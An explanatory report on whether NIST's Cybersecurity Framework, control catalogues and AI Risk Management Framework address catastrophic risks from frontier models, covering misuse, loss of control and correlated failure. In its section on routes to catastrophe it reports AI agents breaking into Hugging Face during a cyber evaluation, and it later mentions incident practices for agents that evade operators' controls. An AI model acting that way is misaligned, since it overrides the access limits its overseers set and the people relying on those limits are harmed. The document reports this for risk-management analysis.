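# How general AI risk-management frameworks cover catastrophic risks from frontier models

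## General frameworks, frontier models and catastrophic risk

A risk-management framework is a document that sorts the work of managing risk into groups of activities and states what each group should achieve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two prominent ones, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) for protecting computer systems and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for AI systems of every kind. Both are voluntary, and both are general enough for organizations as different as hospitals, banks and software companies to use.

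A few companies train AI models whose misuse or malfunction could cause mass harm. These companies can use the general frameworks, but guidance broad enough for a hospital's scheduling software may not cover a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

### Risk, and the documents that deal with it

In the AI RMF, NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. By that measure, an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people equals a hazard that reliably kills ten people every year, since both average ten expected deaths a year. A society can absorb the second indefinitely but might never recover from the first, so anyone who deals with catastrophic risk has to consider probability and magnitude separately as well as their product.

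Most standards divide risk management into similar steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out these steps, then reviews what remains unsolved at each. An organisation first defines the scope of the exercise and the criteria for an acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each event would be, compares the result with its criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. An organisation can fail to manage a catastrophic risk at any of these steps. For example, it may not identify the risk, or it may identify the risk without having decided how much of it is acceptable.

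To guard against the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, a framework states an outcome, such as "only authorised people can reach the organisation's valuable assets", and leaves the method open. A control specifies a method, such as requiring two named employees to approve any copy of the weights. NIST keeps a separate catalogue of cybersecurity controls, Special Publication 800-53, which contains 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). A standard is a specification that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts through a formal process, and some standards contain requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. A law is binding, and a state can penalise those who break it.

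NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but large developers are not entirely free to ignore them. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points out that insurers or courts may expect a company to show reasonable use of NIST guidance as part of due care. Legislators also sometimes make "soft law" (norms without legal force) binding by requiring a sector to comply with a particular standard. Gaps in a voluntary framework can therefore carry over into what courts and regulators expect of companies.

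### Frontier models and the routes to catastrophe

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that people can use the model for many tasks its developer did not specifically design it for. Because the highest level of capability changes over time, the definition sets no fixed technical criteria. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counted only models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Ee and colleagues adopted that definition, which, read literally, excludes every existing model.

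The US government plans to identify frontier models with a secret benchmark rather than a definition. An executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury to develop the benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models qualify, as heise online reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers may ask in advance whether a model still in progress is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the threshold is.

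Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event with very large loss of life, economic damage or social disruption. This definition sets no numerical threshold. Barrett and colleagues tried to make it usable by adapting the impact scale in NIST's guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30. They followed the scale closely, but widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences. It is mildly encouraging for general methods that the scale needed so few changes, but it rates only how bad an event would be, and the event's probability is harder to estimate.

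Researchers and officials worry about three main routes to such an event. One is misuse, in which somebody uses a capable model to prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The model need not malfunction to supply knowledge or labour that the attacker would otherwise lack. Ee and colleagues recorded in 2023 that members of Congress had proposed legislation to study how AI might help people develop bioweapons and novel pathogens, and that US officials were concerned about the planning of cyberattacks. In its post *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the most dangerous level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy.

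An AI system could also do great harm by acting outside human control, with no attacker involved. Barrett and colleagues thought that advanced systems would become harder to control safely as they grew more capable, but they had few real cases to point to. Some have occurred since. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a July 2026 episode in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI cyber evaluation. The episode was not catastrophic in the sense above, but it makes it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative.

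Correlated failure gets less attention. Suppose ten hospitals, banks and power companies each run a different AI system, and each system fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten systems are instead built on the same model, and a single flaw in it causes the failures, that chance may be as high as one in a hundred. No individual organisation would notice the difference, because its own system would still fail on one day in a hundred. Barrett and colleagues count failures of this kind, across several high-stakes fields at once, among the catastrophic risks of general-purpose AI.

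Washington has begun to respond to these dangers, so far mainly by request. The June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before wider release, and compliance is voluntary, as Scientific American explained in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary document. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), lists its four layers:

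- internal controls that watch for cyber, biological, chemical and similar dangers while a model is in training or in use, and that stop it from hacking or getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

According to the accord, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have all four layers. The first covers misuse and at least part of loss of control. None of the four, as Arnold & Porter describe them, specifies how much risk is too much. Somebody will have to supply that detail, and general frameworks are an obvious place to look for it.

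### Why a framework for everyone may suit a frontier developer badly

Timing explains part of the problem. Standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and largely before general-purpose models arrived. Ziosi and colleagues put ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, in that group. Revising the standards would fix problems caused by their age, but there are deeper reasons to expect a poor fit.

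Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have nothing to do with the developer. Ordinary corporate risk management protects the organisation's own objectives, and ISO 31000, the general standard on risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with opportunities included. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it costs it nothing extra. A process that serves the company well can therefore leave outsiders bearing nearly all of the risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, starts instead from the probability and severity of harm to people, and Ziosi and colleagues prefer it for frontier AI for that reason. The AI RMF also addresses harm to outsiders better than ISO 31000 does. Barrett and colleagues credit it with prompting users to consider harm to society as well as to individuals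 and groups.

Safety work usually begins with a product's intended use. The maker of an infusion pump knows roughly who will operate it, on whom and in what sort of building, and can list the hazards from there. A frontier model is used to draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, often inside products from companies that its developer has never dealt with. Ee and colleagues conclude that the abilities, uses and risks of such models are difficult to identify in full. A developer can still state an intended use, but the statement will provide little information.

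Developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it, when tests may reveal abilities that earlier versions gave no reason to expect. Ee and colleagues give the example of a model that clearly explains how to create a bioweapon when asked. They were warning about what might happen, not reporting an observed case, and developers have since had three more years of practice at testing. Even so, by the time a developer knows that a model is dangerous, the model already exists, and somebody could steal it or run it.

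There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Car insurers can count crashes, but the count for a disaster that has never happened is zero, which is compatible with a tiny risk or a large one. Ee and colleagues describe an accident that shows how misleading a clean record can be. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last one held. Because neither bomb exploded, a record of accidental nuclear explosions would omit the accident. Ee and colleagues draw from it the principle of "defence in depth", which means placing several independent layers of protection between a fault and a disaster, because no one can know in advance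 which layer will fail.

Ee and colleagues argue that general frameworks can still help frontier developers. They compared organising risk management by function, by stage of development and by attackers' methods. They advised developers and policymakers to start with the functional approach of the AI RMF, with supplements, because it was the most detailed of the three. Its broad categories, such as governance or protection against insiders, also help against threats that nobody has yet thought of. Ee and colleagues concede that such a framework makes it hard to set priorities or to tell whether it covers every threat. NIST kept its guidance general so that many kinds of organisation would adopt it, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that it lacked the resources to cover catastrophic risks in depth as well.

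The disagreement is over how much additional guidance can fix. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three types. Some persist because organisations fail to do what experts already agree on, and clearer guidance could help with those. Others arise where new safety practices at AI developers conflict with established risk management, so one or the other has to change. The rest reflect missing science, which rewording a framework cannot supply. Their review has authors from more than a dozen institutions and proposes no solutions. It is not wholly independent of the earlier guidance by Barrett and colleagues, because Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley co-wrote both.

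### NIST, its AI centre and "super intelligence"

NIST works with industry and other interested parties to develop voluntary AI standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). A separate centre within NIST tests AI models. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Lutnick planned to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

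The second change altered little besides the name. The tasks on NIST's page for CAISSI match those that the Department of Commerce published for CAISI almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is the main point of contact in government for AI companies, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. In those evaluations it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which covers the misuse route well. The list of tasks does not include loss of control or correlated failure, but the centre's work may be wider than the list. By mid-November 2026 NIST was announcing the centre's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

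An executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, published on the White House site, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the full text of the order, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term for now has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into statute.

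Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task, while the federal term "super intelligence" includes even spam filters. Tom's Hardware warned of the confusion in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The order does not change older documents, so the AI RMF keeps its title. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017 and updated the day after the order, still lists it as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

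## Functions and outcomes in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST built the AI RMF on a plan it had already used for computer security in the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The CSF originated in a 2013 executive order and the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, according to ControlForge's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a reference page for security practitioners. The CSF was previously titled "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", where critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, whose failure can hurt people far outside the company that runs them. NIST dropped that title in February 2024 with version 2.0, which is intended for organisations of every size and sector (NIST, 2024).

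### Six functions, 22 categories, 106 outcomes

The central part of the CSF is the Core, a list of outcomes in three levels. Six functions form the top level. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, and every subcategory states one outcome. A count of the entries gives 22 categories and 106 subcategories:

| Function | What the organisation should achieve | Categories | Subcategories |
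| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | It has a strategy, expectations and a policy for cybersecurity risk, and monitors them | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | It understands its current risks | 3 | 21 |
| Protect | It uses safeguards against those risks | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | It finds and analyses possible attacks | 2 | 11 |
| Respond | It acts on the incidents it detects | 4 | 13 |
| Recover | It restores what an incident damaged | 2 | 8 |
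| Total | | 22 | 106 |

The numbers in the labels don't reliably show how many subcategories a category has. Incident Analysis, a category of the Respond function, has labels numbered up to 08 but only four subcategories, because NIST left gaps in the numbering where it had moved outcomes from the previous version elsewhere.

NIST expects an organisation to govern, identify, protect and detect continuously, and to always be ready to respond to incidents and recover from them, so the functions are not stages. Govern is at the centre of NIST's diagram because it shapes how the organisation carries out the other five functions.

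Govern is also the newest function. Earlier versions placed governance inside Identify, and NIST explains in its answers to common questions that this made it hard to see how governance supported the rest of the work. Making Govern a separate function also brought the CSF into line with the AI RMF, which already had a Govern function and had taken its three levels from the CSF.

### From Protect to a single control

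Suppose a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers. Under the Protect function, it should use safeguards of its choice against its cybersecurity risks. One of Protect's categories, Identity Management, Authentication, and Access Control (PR.AA), is more specific. The company should limit access to its assets to authorised people, services and hardware, and manage that access in proportion to its own assessment of the risk of unauthorised entry.

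Subcategory PR.AA-05 is more specific. The company should set out access permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them. The permissions should follow the principles of least privilege (nobody has more access than their work requires) and separation of duties (nobody can complete a sensitive operation alone). The company still has to decide which technology to use, how often to review permissions and how many people may hold each one. NIST publishes examples, but says they are neither a complete list nor a required minimum. One of them, which myctrl.tools reproduces, is to review privileges whenever somebody changes roles or leaves.

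The company can look for methods in NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. (Ee and colleagues found no equivalent for AI in 2023.) The software vendor Cloudaware links at least ten of the catalogue's controls to PR.AA-05, so no single control is likely to achieve the whole outcome. One of them, AC-6 ("Least Privilege"), limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access they need for their assigned tasks, according to the text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. NIST adds that an organisation should consider creating extra roles and accounts for this purpose. For instance, backup software could run under an account that can only make backups.

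AC-6 is far more specific than "use safeguards", but the organisation still decides who does which tasks. A developer could comply while giving a thousand researchers access to the weights, if experiments on its newest model were part of every researcher's job. It would also comply if it assigned those experiments to five people, and a thief would then have far fewer accounts to try.

### Profiles, tiers and references

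An organisation applies the Core by writing a profile of itself. A current profile records which outcomes it achieves now and to what extent, and a target profile records the outcomes it has chosen to aim for. NIST suggests five steps:

1. Set the scope, which may be the whole organisation or something as narrow as ransomware attacks on its financial systems.
2. Gather information, such as policies, existing safeguards and the standards the organisation follows.
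3. Write the profile.
4. Analyse the gaps between the current and target profiles, and draw up a plan in order of priority.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profile.

For PR.AA-05, a developer's current profile might record that a policy exists but that 300 people can copy the weights and nobody has reviewed the list this year. The target profile might specify 20 people and a monthly review. The plan would then name who must remove the other 280 people's permissions and set a deadline.

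NIST (2026) recommends drawing up such plans by following "informative references", which link each outcome to related material in other documents, as in the link from PR.AA-05 to AC-6. This advice comes from a draft guide of March 2026. The final version, *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Informative References Quick-Start Guide* (Quinn, Eliot and colleagues, 2026), came out in August. References also help organisations that have to satisfy several standards. For example, an organisation that uses the CSF and wants to adopt ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, can look up which requirements it already meets, which it does not, and which conflict with its current practices.

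Outside organisations can also submit references. NIST makes limited checks that a submission follows its guidelines, but it does not test whether the mapping is correct. A reference therefore shows that somebody judged a control relevant to an outcome, but it is not evidence that the control achieves that outcome.

Organisations with common concerns can share a community profile, which is a baseline for one sector, technology or type of threat. For example, the financial sector's CRI Profile supplements PR.AA-05 with a narrower statement on limiting access privileges, as a mapping by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is a similar profile for AI.

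The CSF also has four tiers, which describe how systematically an organisation manages cybersecurity risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), it deals with risks case by case. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved its practices, but the whole organisation may not follow them. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the practices are formal policy across the organisation, and at Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation keeps adjusting them as threats and technology change. NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher tier when their risks or mandates are greater, or when a cost-benefit analysis favours it.

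A high tier does not imply low risk. A Tier 4 organisation budgets according to its risk tolerance, so one with a very high tolerance could reach the top tier while knowingly taking risks that the people around it would reject.

### The case for stating outcomes

Outcomes can stay useful as technology changes. The current edition of NIST's control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), predates today's AI agents. But an agent that runs commands for an employee is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 applies to it as written. PR.AA-05, one level up, is more general still and does not mention users or processes.

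The division into levels also lets NIST update the details without issuing a new version of the CSF. In August 2025, for example, it issued a minor release of the catalogue that added three controls or control enhancements and revised an existing one. NIST keeps updates to the CSF infrequent so that users have a stable framework to work with.

Least privilege is a good example of the broad measures that Ee and colleagues argue also help against unforeseen threats. An intruder who steals an engineer's password, bribes the engineer or takes over the engineer's software initially gets only as much access as the engineer had. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists known attack techniques that least privilege protects against, including extracting login credentials from an operating system. The list is not evidence about unknown techniques, but least privilege limits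 what an intruder can reach however the intruder got in, so some of the protection should carry over.

The framework applies less well to the misuse of a frontier model. A customer who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is using access that the developer sold them, so the developer can achieve every outcome in the access-control category without preventing the conversation.

### Weak measures and missing priorities

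CSF outcomes leave organisations free to choose their methods, which makes the outcomes durable but also easy to claim. NIST allows a current profile to include outcomes that an organisation has achieved or is "attempting to achieve". One company might enforce its access policy by having a manager check a spreadsheet once a year, while another uses automatic checks and two-person approval, and both could list PR.AA-05. NIST does ask them to describe how, or how far, they achieve each outcome, so an accurate profile would show the difference. But the CSF has no certification scheme, as ControlForge notes, so a company can say it uses the framework without having an auditor check its profile against its actual practices.

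The Core does not rank its outcomes by the harm that would follow from missing them. NIST warns that the order and size of the Core's parts do not indicate their importance, and that the outcomes are not a checklist. Scoring a company by the number of outcomes it meets can give absurd results. A company that meets every outcome except RS.MI-01, "Incidents are contained", would score 105 out of 106 (99%), the same as a company that misses only RC.CO-04, which covers sharing public updates on recovery.

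Each organisation judges for itself how severe a risk is. It should record the likelihood and potential impact of threats (ID.RA-04), use both to set priorities (ID.RA-05), and state how much risk it will tolerate (GV.RM-02), an amount NIST does not specify.

No outcome in the Core mentions harm to society. The risk-assessment category concerns risk to "the organization, assets, and individuals", and the organisation ranks its assets partly by their impact on its own mission. Under Govern, however, the organisation should consider what external stakeholders need and which of its services they depend on. A developer could read "stakeholders" to include everyone a stolen model might harm, but could equally limit the term to customers, investors and regulators.

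SP 800-53 grades controls to some extent. STIG Viewer lists AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would cause moderate or high harm. The scale has no level above high, even for failures that could kill many people.

### A separate document for the most capable attackers

Cybersecurity has its own extreme case, an attacker with a state's resources, which NIST addresses in a separate document, SP 800-172. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the first version, published in February 2021, in May 2026. SP 800-172 covers unclassified information that must be protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, when contractors or other outside organisations hold it and it belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset.

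The document addresses the "advanced persistent threat". In the last public draft of the revision, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) define this as an adversary with the expertise and resources to attack by several routes, including cyber attacks, physical attacks and deception. The adversary keeps trying over a long period, avoids detection and adapts to the defence. The law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) associates the term with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

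An organisation must already meet the basic requirements of SP 800-171, which include least privilege. SP 800-172 adds requirements meant to make systems hard to penetrate, limit the damage an intruder can do, and prepare the organisation to keep working during an attack and recover from it. It assumes that a skilled attacker may get in despite the best safeguards, so many of the requirements concern what happens next. One is to set up decoys, which are fake components that attract an attacker and let defenders study the attack. Others include requiring two people to authorise sensitive operations and periodically restoring systems to a known state.

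Federal agencies choose which of these requirements to apply and impose them through contracts, grants or other agreements. Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select all of them. The draft gave no guidance on which programmes or assets count as critical, or on which threats justify the stricter requirements. Some requirements also contain blanks, such as a time period or a mechanism. If no agency fills in a blank, the contractor must, and it can choose a lenient value even in a strict requirement.

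Contracts can also lag behind NIST's revisions. The May 2026 version added 80 controls and withdrew 12, by Wiley's count. The top level of the US military's certification programme for contractors still uses 24 controls from the 2021 version, and replacing them will take further rulemaking. However, contractors at that level must pass a government assessment, which the CSF does not require.

An AI developer that fears a state will steal its weights could adopt SP 800-172 voluntarily. The document stands out for the skill of the attacker it assumes. Ross and Pillitteri's only assumption about harm is that the information has at least a "moderate" impact value on a federal scale, and they let agencies decide which programmes need more protection. The requirements protect information and the systems that hold it. They can help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but they were not written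 to establish whether the model is safe for its developer to run.

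## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and what it says about catastrophe

Unlike the CSF, the AI RMF deals with harm from AI systems themselves. Congress called for such a resource in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 discusses risk and describes a trustworthy AI system. Part 2 contains the Core, which has functions, categories and subcategories like the CSF's. The word "catastrophic" appears once, in Part 1. Part 2 contains all the outcomes that an organisation would work through, and none of them mentions catastrophe.

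### What each function takes in and produces

The Core has four functions. NIST's tables list 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

| Function | Takes in | Produces | Categories | Subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Laws, the organisation's values and its risk tolerance | Policies, clear responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The system's purpose, users and setting | A record of possible impacts and a first decision on whether to go ahead | 5 | 18 |
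| Measure | The risks recorded under Map | Test results, and a note of the risks left unmeasured | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | The results of Map and Measure | Priorities, responses and plans for incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | | 19 | 72 |

For example, a hospital might want software to predict which patients will miss appointments. Under Govern, it names a manager who is responsible for the software. Under Map, staff realise that the hospital might double-book patients the software marks as unreliable, many of whom are poor. Under Measure, they compare error rates for richer and poorer patients. Under Manage, they fix the software, limit its use or drop it.

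The Govern function gives executives responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI (Govern 2.3). It also ties the amount of risk-management work to the organisation's risk tolerance (Govern 1.3), so a company willing to bear more risk can do less of that work.

In the Map function, the organisation gathers the information that the later functions depend on. Under Map 1.1, it documents the system's intended purposes, its expected users and its possible effects on people, society and the planet. Map 5.1 covers the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact". NIST expects the organisation to know enough by the end of Map to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying the system.

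Measure is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. Thirteen of them are in Measure 2, which mostly covers testing. Measure 2.6, on safety, is met when the system to be deployed "is demonstrated to be safe", the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and the system can fail without causing harm. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation starts with the most significant risks identified in the Map function and documents those it will not or cannot measure.

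In the Manage function, the organisation uses the findings to decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1), rank the risks (1.2) and plan a response to the most important ones (1.3). NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. The organisation also needs a way to switch the system off (2.4).

NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, then to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the process as the system changes. But it lets them take the functions in another order and choose only some of the subcategories. A company that says it uses the AI RMF may therefore be working towards all 72 outcomes or only five. NIST also left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework is effective, so version 1.0 contains no evidence that organisations that use it have safer systems.

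### Trustworthiness and the Playbook

NIST describes a trustworthy AI system by seven characteristics:

- validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its intended job consistently;
- safety;
- security and resilience, or the ability to withstand attacks and unexpected events;
- accountability and transparency, which let people find out about the system and who answers for it;
- explainability and interpretability, which help people understand how it reaches an output and what the output means;
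- protection of privacy;
- fairness, including the control of harmful bias.

The other characteristics depend on validity and reliability, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in other ways. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST does not assign weights for resolving such conflicts and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a high score for fairness should not compensate for a danger to people's lives.

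This list suits the hospital's software better than a frontier model. A system that predicts missed appointments should be accurate, but accurate instructions for growing a pathogen are more dangerous than wrong ones. NIST's definition of safety, taken from an international standard, is that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Those conditions are hard to define for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all its uses. NIST does cover misuse under "secure and resilient", which includes "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data".

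The AI RMF Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. It is also voluntary, and users take from it what suits their needs and interests. In 2023 NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently and to consider comments twice a year. NIST could therefore add new advice about severe harm to the Playbook long before it revises the Core.

### Protecting, detecting, responding and recovering

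In the CSF, 54 of the 106 outcomes belong to Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF has none of these functions, but some of its subcategories cover similar work:

| CSF function | Nearest material in the AI RMF |
| --- | --- |
| Govern | Govern |
| Identify | Map, and the parts of Measure that assess risks |
| Protect | Map 4.2 (identifying internal controls), Measure 2.7 (evaluating security and resilience), Manage 1.3 (planning responses to major risks) |
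| Detect | Govern 4.3 (testing and identifying incidents), Measure 2.4 (monitoring systems in use), Measure 3.1 (tracking new risks) |
| Respond | Govern 6.2 (failures of other companies' data or systems), Manage 2.3 (previously unknown risks), Manage 2.4 (switching systems off), Manage 4.1 and 4.3 (incidents) |
| Recover | Manage 2.3, 4.1 and 4.3 again |

The CSF and the AI RMF match most closely in their Govern functions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide that builds on the CSF, treats governance as central to all risk management. NIST gives the AI RMF's Govern function the same position.

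The last four rows of the table contain 11 different subcategories, about 15% of the AI RMF's total, whereas the corresponding CSF functions contain just over half of the CSF's outcomes. The AI RMF's subcategories are also broader. Manage 4.3 covers tracking, responding to and recovering from incidents and errors, as well as telling affected people about them. The CSF has 21 outcomes under Respond and Recover, and one of those outcomes concerns only whether the organisation has contained an incident.

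Of the CSF's functions, Protect has the weakest match in the AI RMF. An organisation can find under Measure 2.7 that a system's security is poor, but the framework does not list safeguards to put in place. NIST instead points organisations to the CSF and other existing security guidance. This avoids duplication and works well for problems such as stolen passwords, but less well for misuse by paying customers.

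In 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents at frontier developers in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists five phases (preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting) and traces the practices to a NIST guide on cybersecurity incidents.

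### When development should stop

Most of what NIST wrote about severe harm in version 1.0 concerns priorities. It says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management, and that developers should consider being more transparent and accountable when life and liberty are at stake. In an appendix, NIST adds that AI risks can extend beyond a single enterprise and that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict.

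In Part 1 of the framework, NIST writes that when an AI system presents an unacceptable level of risk, work on the system and its use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST gives three examples of an unacceptable level: significant negative impacts are about to happen, severe harms are already under way, or "catastrophic risks are present".

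This is a strong recommendation for a voluntary document whose stated aims include being "pro-innovation". It covers development as well as deployment, so it applies to a model still in training, and it doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed. A developer that follows it stops by default and may resume only once it can manage the risk.

It is much less clear when a catastrophic risk is "present". If any real possibility of catastrophe counts, the recommendation could apply to several frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra with its Critical cyber rating. The wording favours this broad reading, because NIST names catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level without adding that the organisation must also find it intolerable. However, on the previous page NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance and tells organisations to define a reasonable one where no guidelines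 exist. A developer could infer that a catastrophic risk is unacceptable only above a limit the developer sets itself. Even under the broad reading, the developer could continue by arguing that its safeguards manage the risk "sufficiently", which NIST does not define.

NIST does not specify who makes the decision. Govern 2.3 gives responsibility to the organisation's executives, who also answer for its revenue. Measure 1.3 calls for "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors or both, so a company can meet it using only its own staff. Government bodies and outside auditors have a role only if the company invites them.

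NIST does not specify the evidence either. It correctly notes that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low, but developers still have to decide what to do while their tests are inconclusive. One company could stop training until it had better tests and another could continue, and both could claim to follow the framework.

No subcategory repeats the recommendation to stop. Manage 1.1 comes closest. It covers whether development or deployment should proceed, but mentions only the system's purposes and objectives as grounds for deciding. Manage 2.4 provides for switching off a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and Govern 1.7 covers retiring systems safely. These subcategories give a company the means to stop, but none of them lists catastrophic risk as a reason to do so.

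Suppose a company's executives decide to tolerate a 1% chance that a model will enable a mass-casualty attack, and they estimate from tests that the chance is 0.5%. The remaining risk is within their tolerance, which satisfies Measure 2.6, and they decide under Manage 1.1 to proceed. They have followed the Core, but a 0.5% chance of mass death is a catastrophic risk by any ordinary standard, and Part 1 recommends stopping until the company can manage it.

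The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, criticised this gap in a later submission to NIST. It objected that the AI RMF gives no guidance on tolerable risk thresholds, and asked NIST to explain how to identify unacceptable risks. NIST says in version 1.0 that acceptable risk depends heavily on context. That is reasonable for a framework that must serve both hospitals and banks, but a pandemic would harm people in much the same way whichever company's model had helped to start it. NIST also concedes that a risk-management framework may not be "readily applicable" where organisations cannot yet specify their risk tolerances.

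### A model that could help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model that could coach a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer does not yet know this. It adopts all 72 of the framework's subcategories and does only what each one literally says.

The developer is most likely to notice the hazard in Map, where it documents the model's purposes, users and possible negative impacts on society under Map 1.1. A cautious developer would include attackers among the users, but a less cautious one would list only uses such as writing, programming and studying, and note that the model may sometimes give wrong answers. In its introduction to Map, NIST mentions anticipating risks "beyond intended use" as a benefit of consulting a wide range of people, but no Map subcategory calls for a list of possible misuses.

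A biologist on the team might see the danger, but the framework doesn't require one. Map 1.2 calls for people with varied expertise and Govern 3.1 for a team drawn from several disciplines, but neither specifies which disciplines. A developer could satisfy both with only lawyers, psychologists and engineers.

If nobody raises the hazard during Map, most of Measure won't cover it either. Eight of the 13 subcategories in Measure 2, including those on safety and security, apply to matters "as identified in the MAP function". The developer can therefore complete all eight without asking the model any questions about pathogens. The developer might also count the model's accurate answers about biology as evidence that the model is valid and reliable.

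Suppose someone does raise the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic. Under Map 5.1, the developer estimates the likelihood and magnitude of an attack, using sources such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. These sources include no AI-assisted pandemic, so the developer would have to rely on the "other data" that NIST also allows, such as its own tests. Under Measure 1.1, the developer starts with the most significant risks, which should put this one near the top, but it may leave a risk unmeasured if it documents that decision. It needs to consult outside biologists only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (Measure 1.3).

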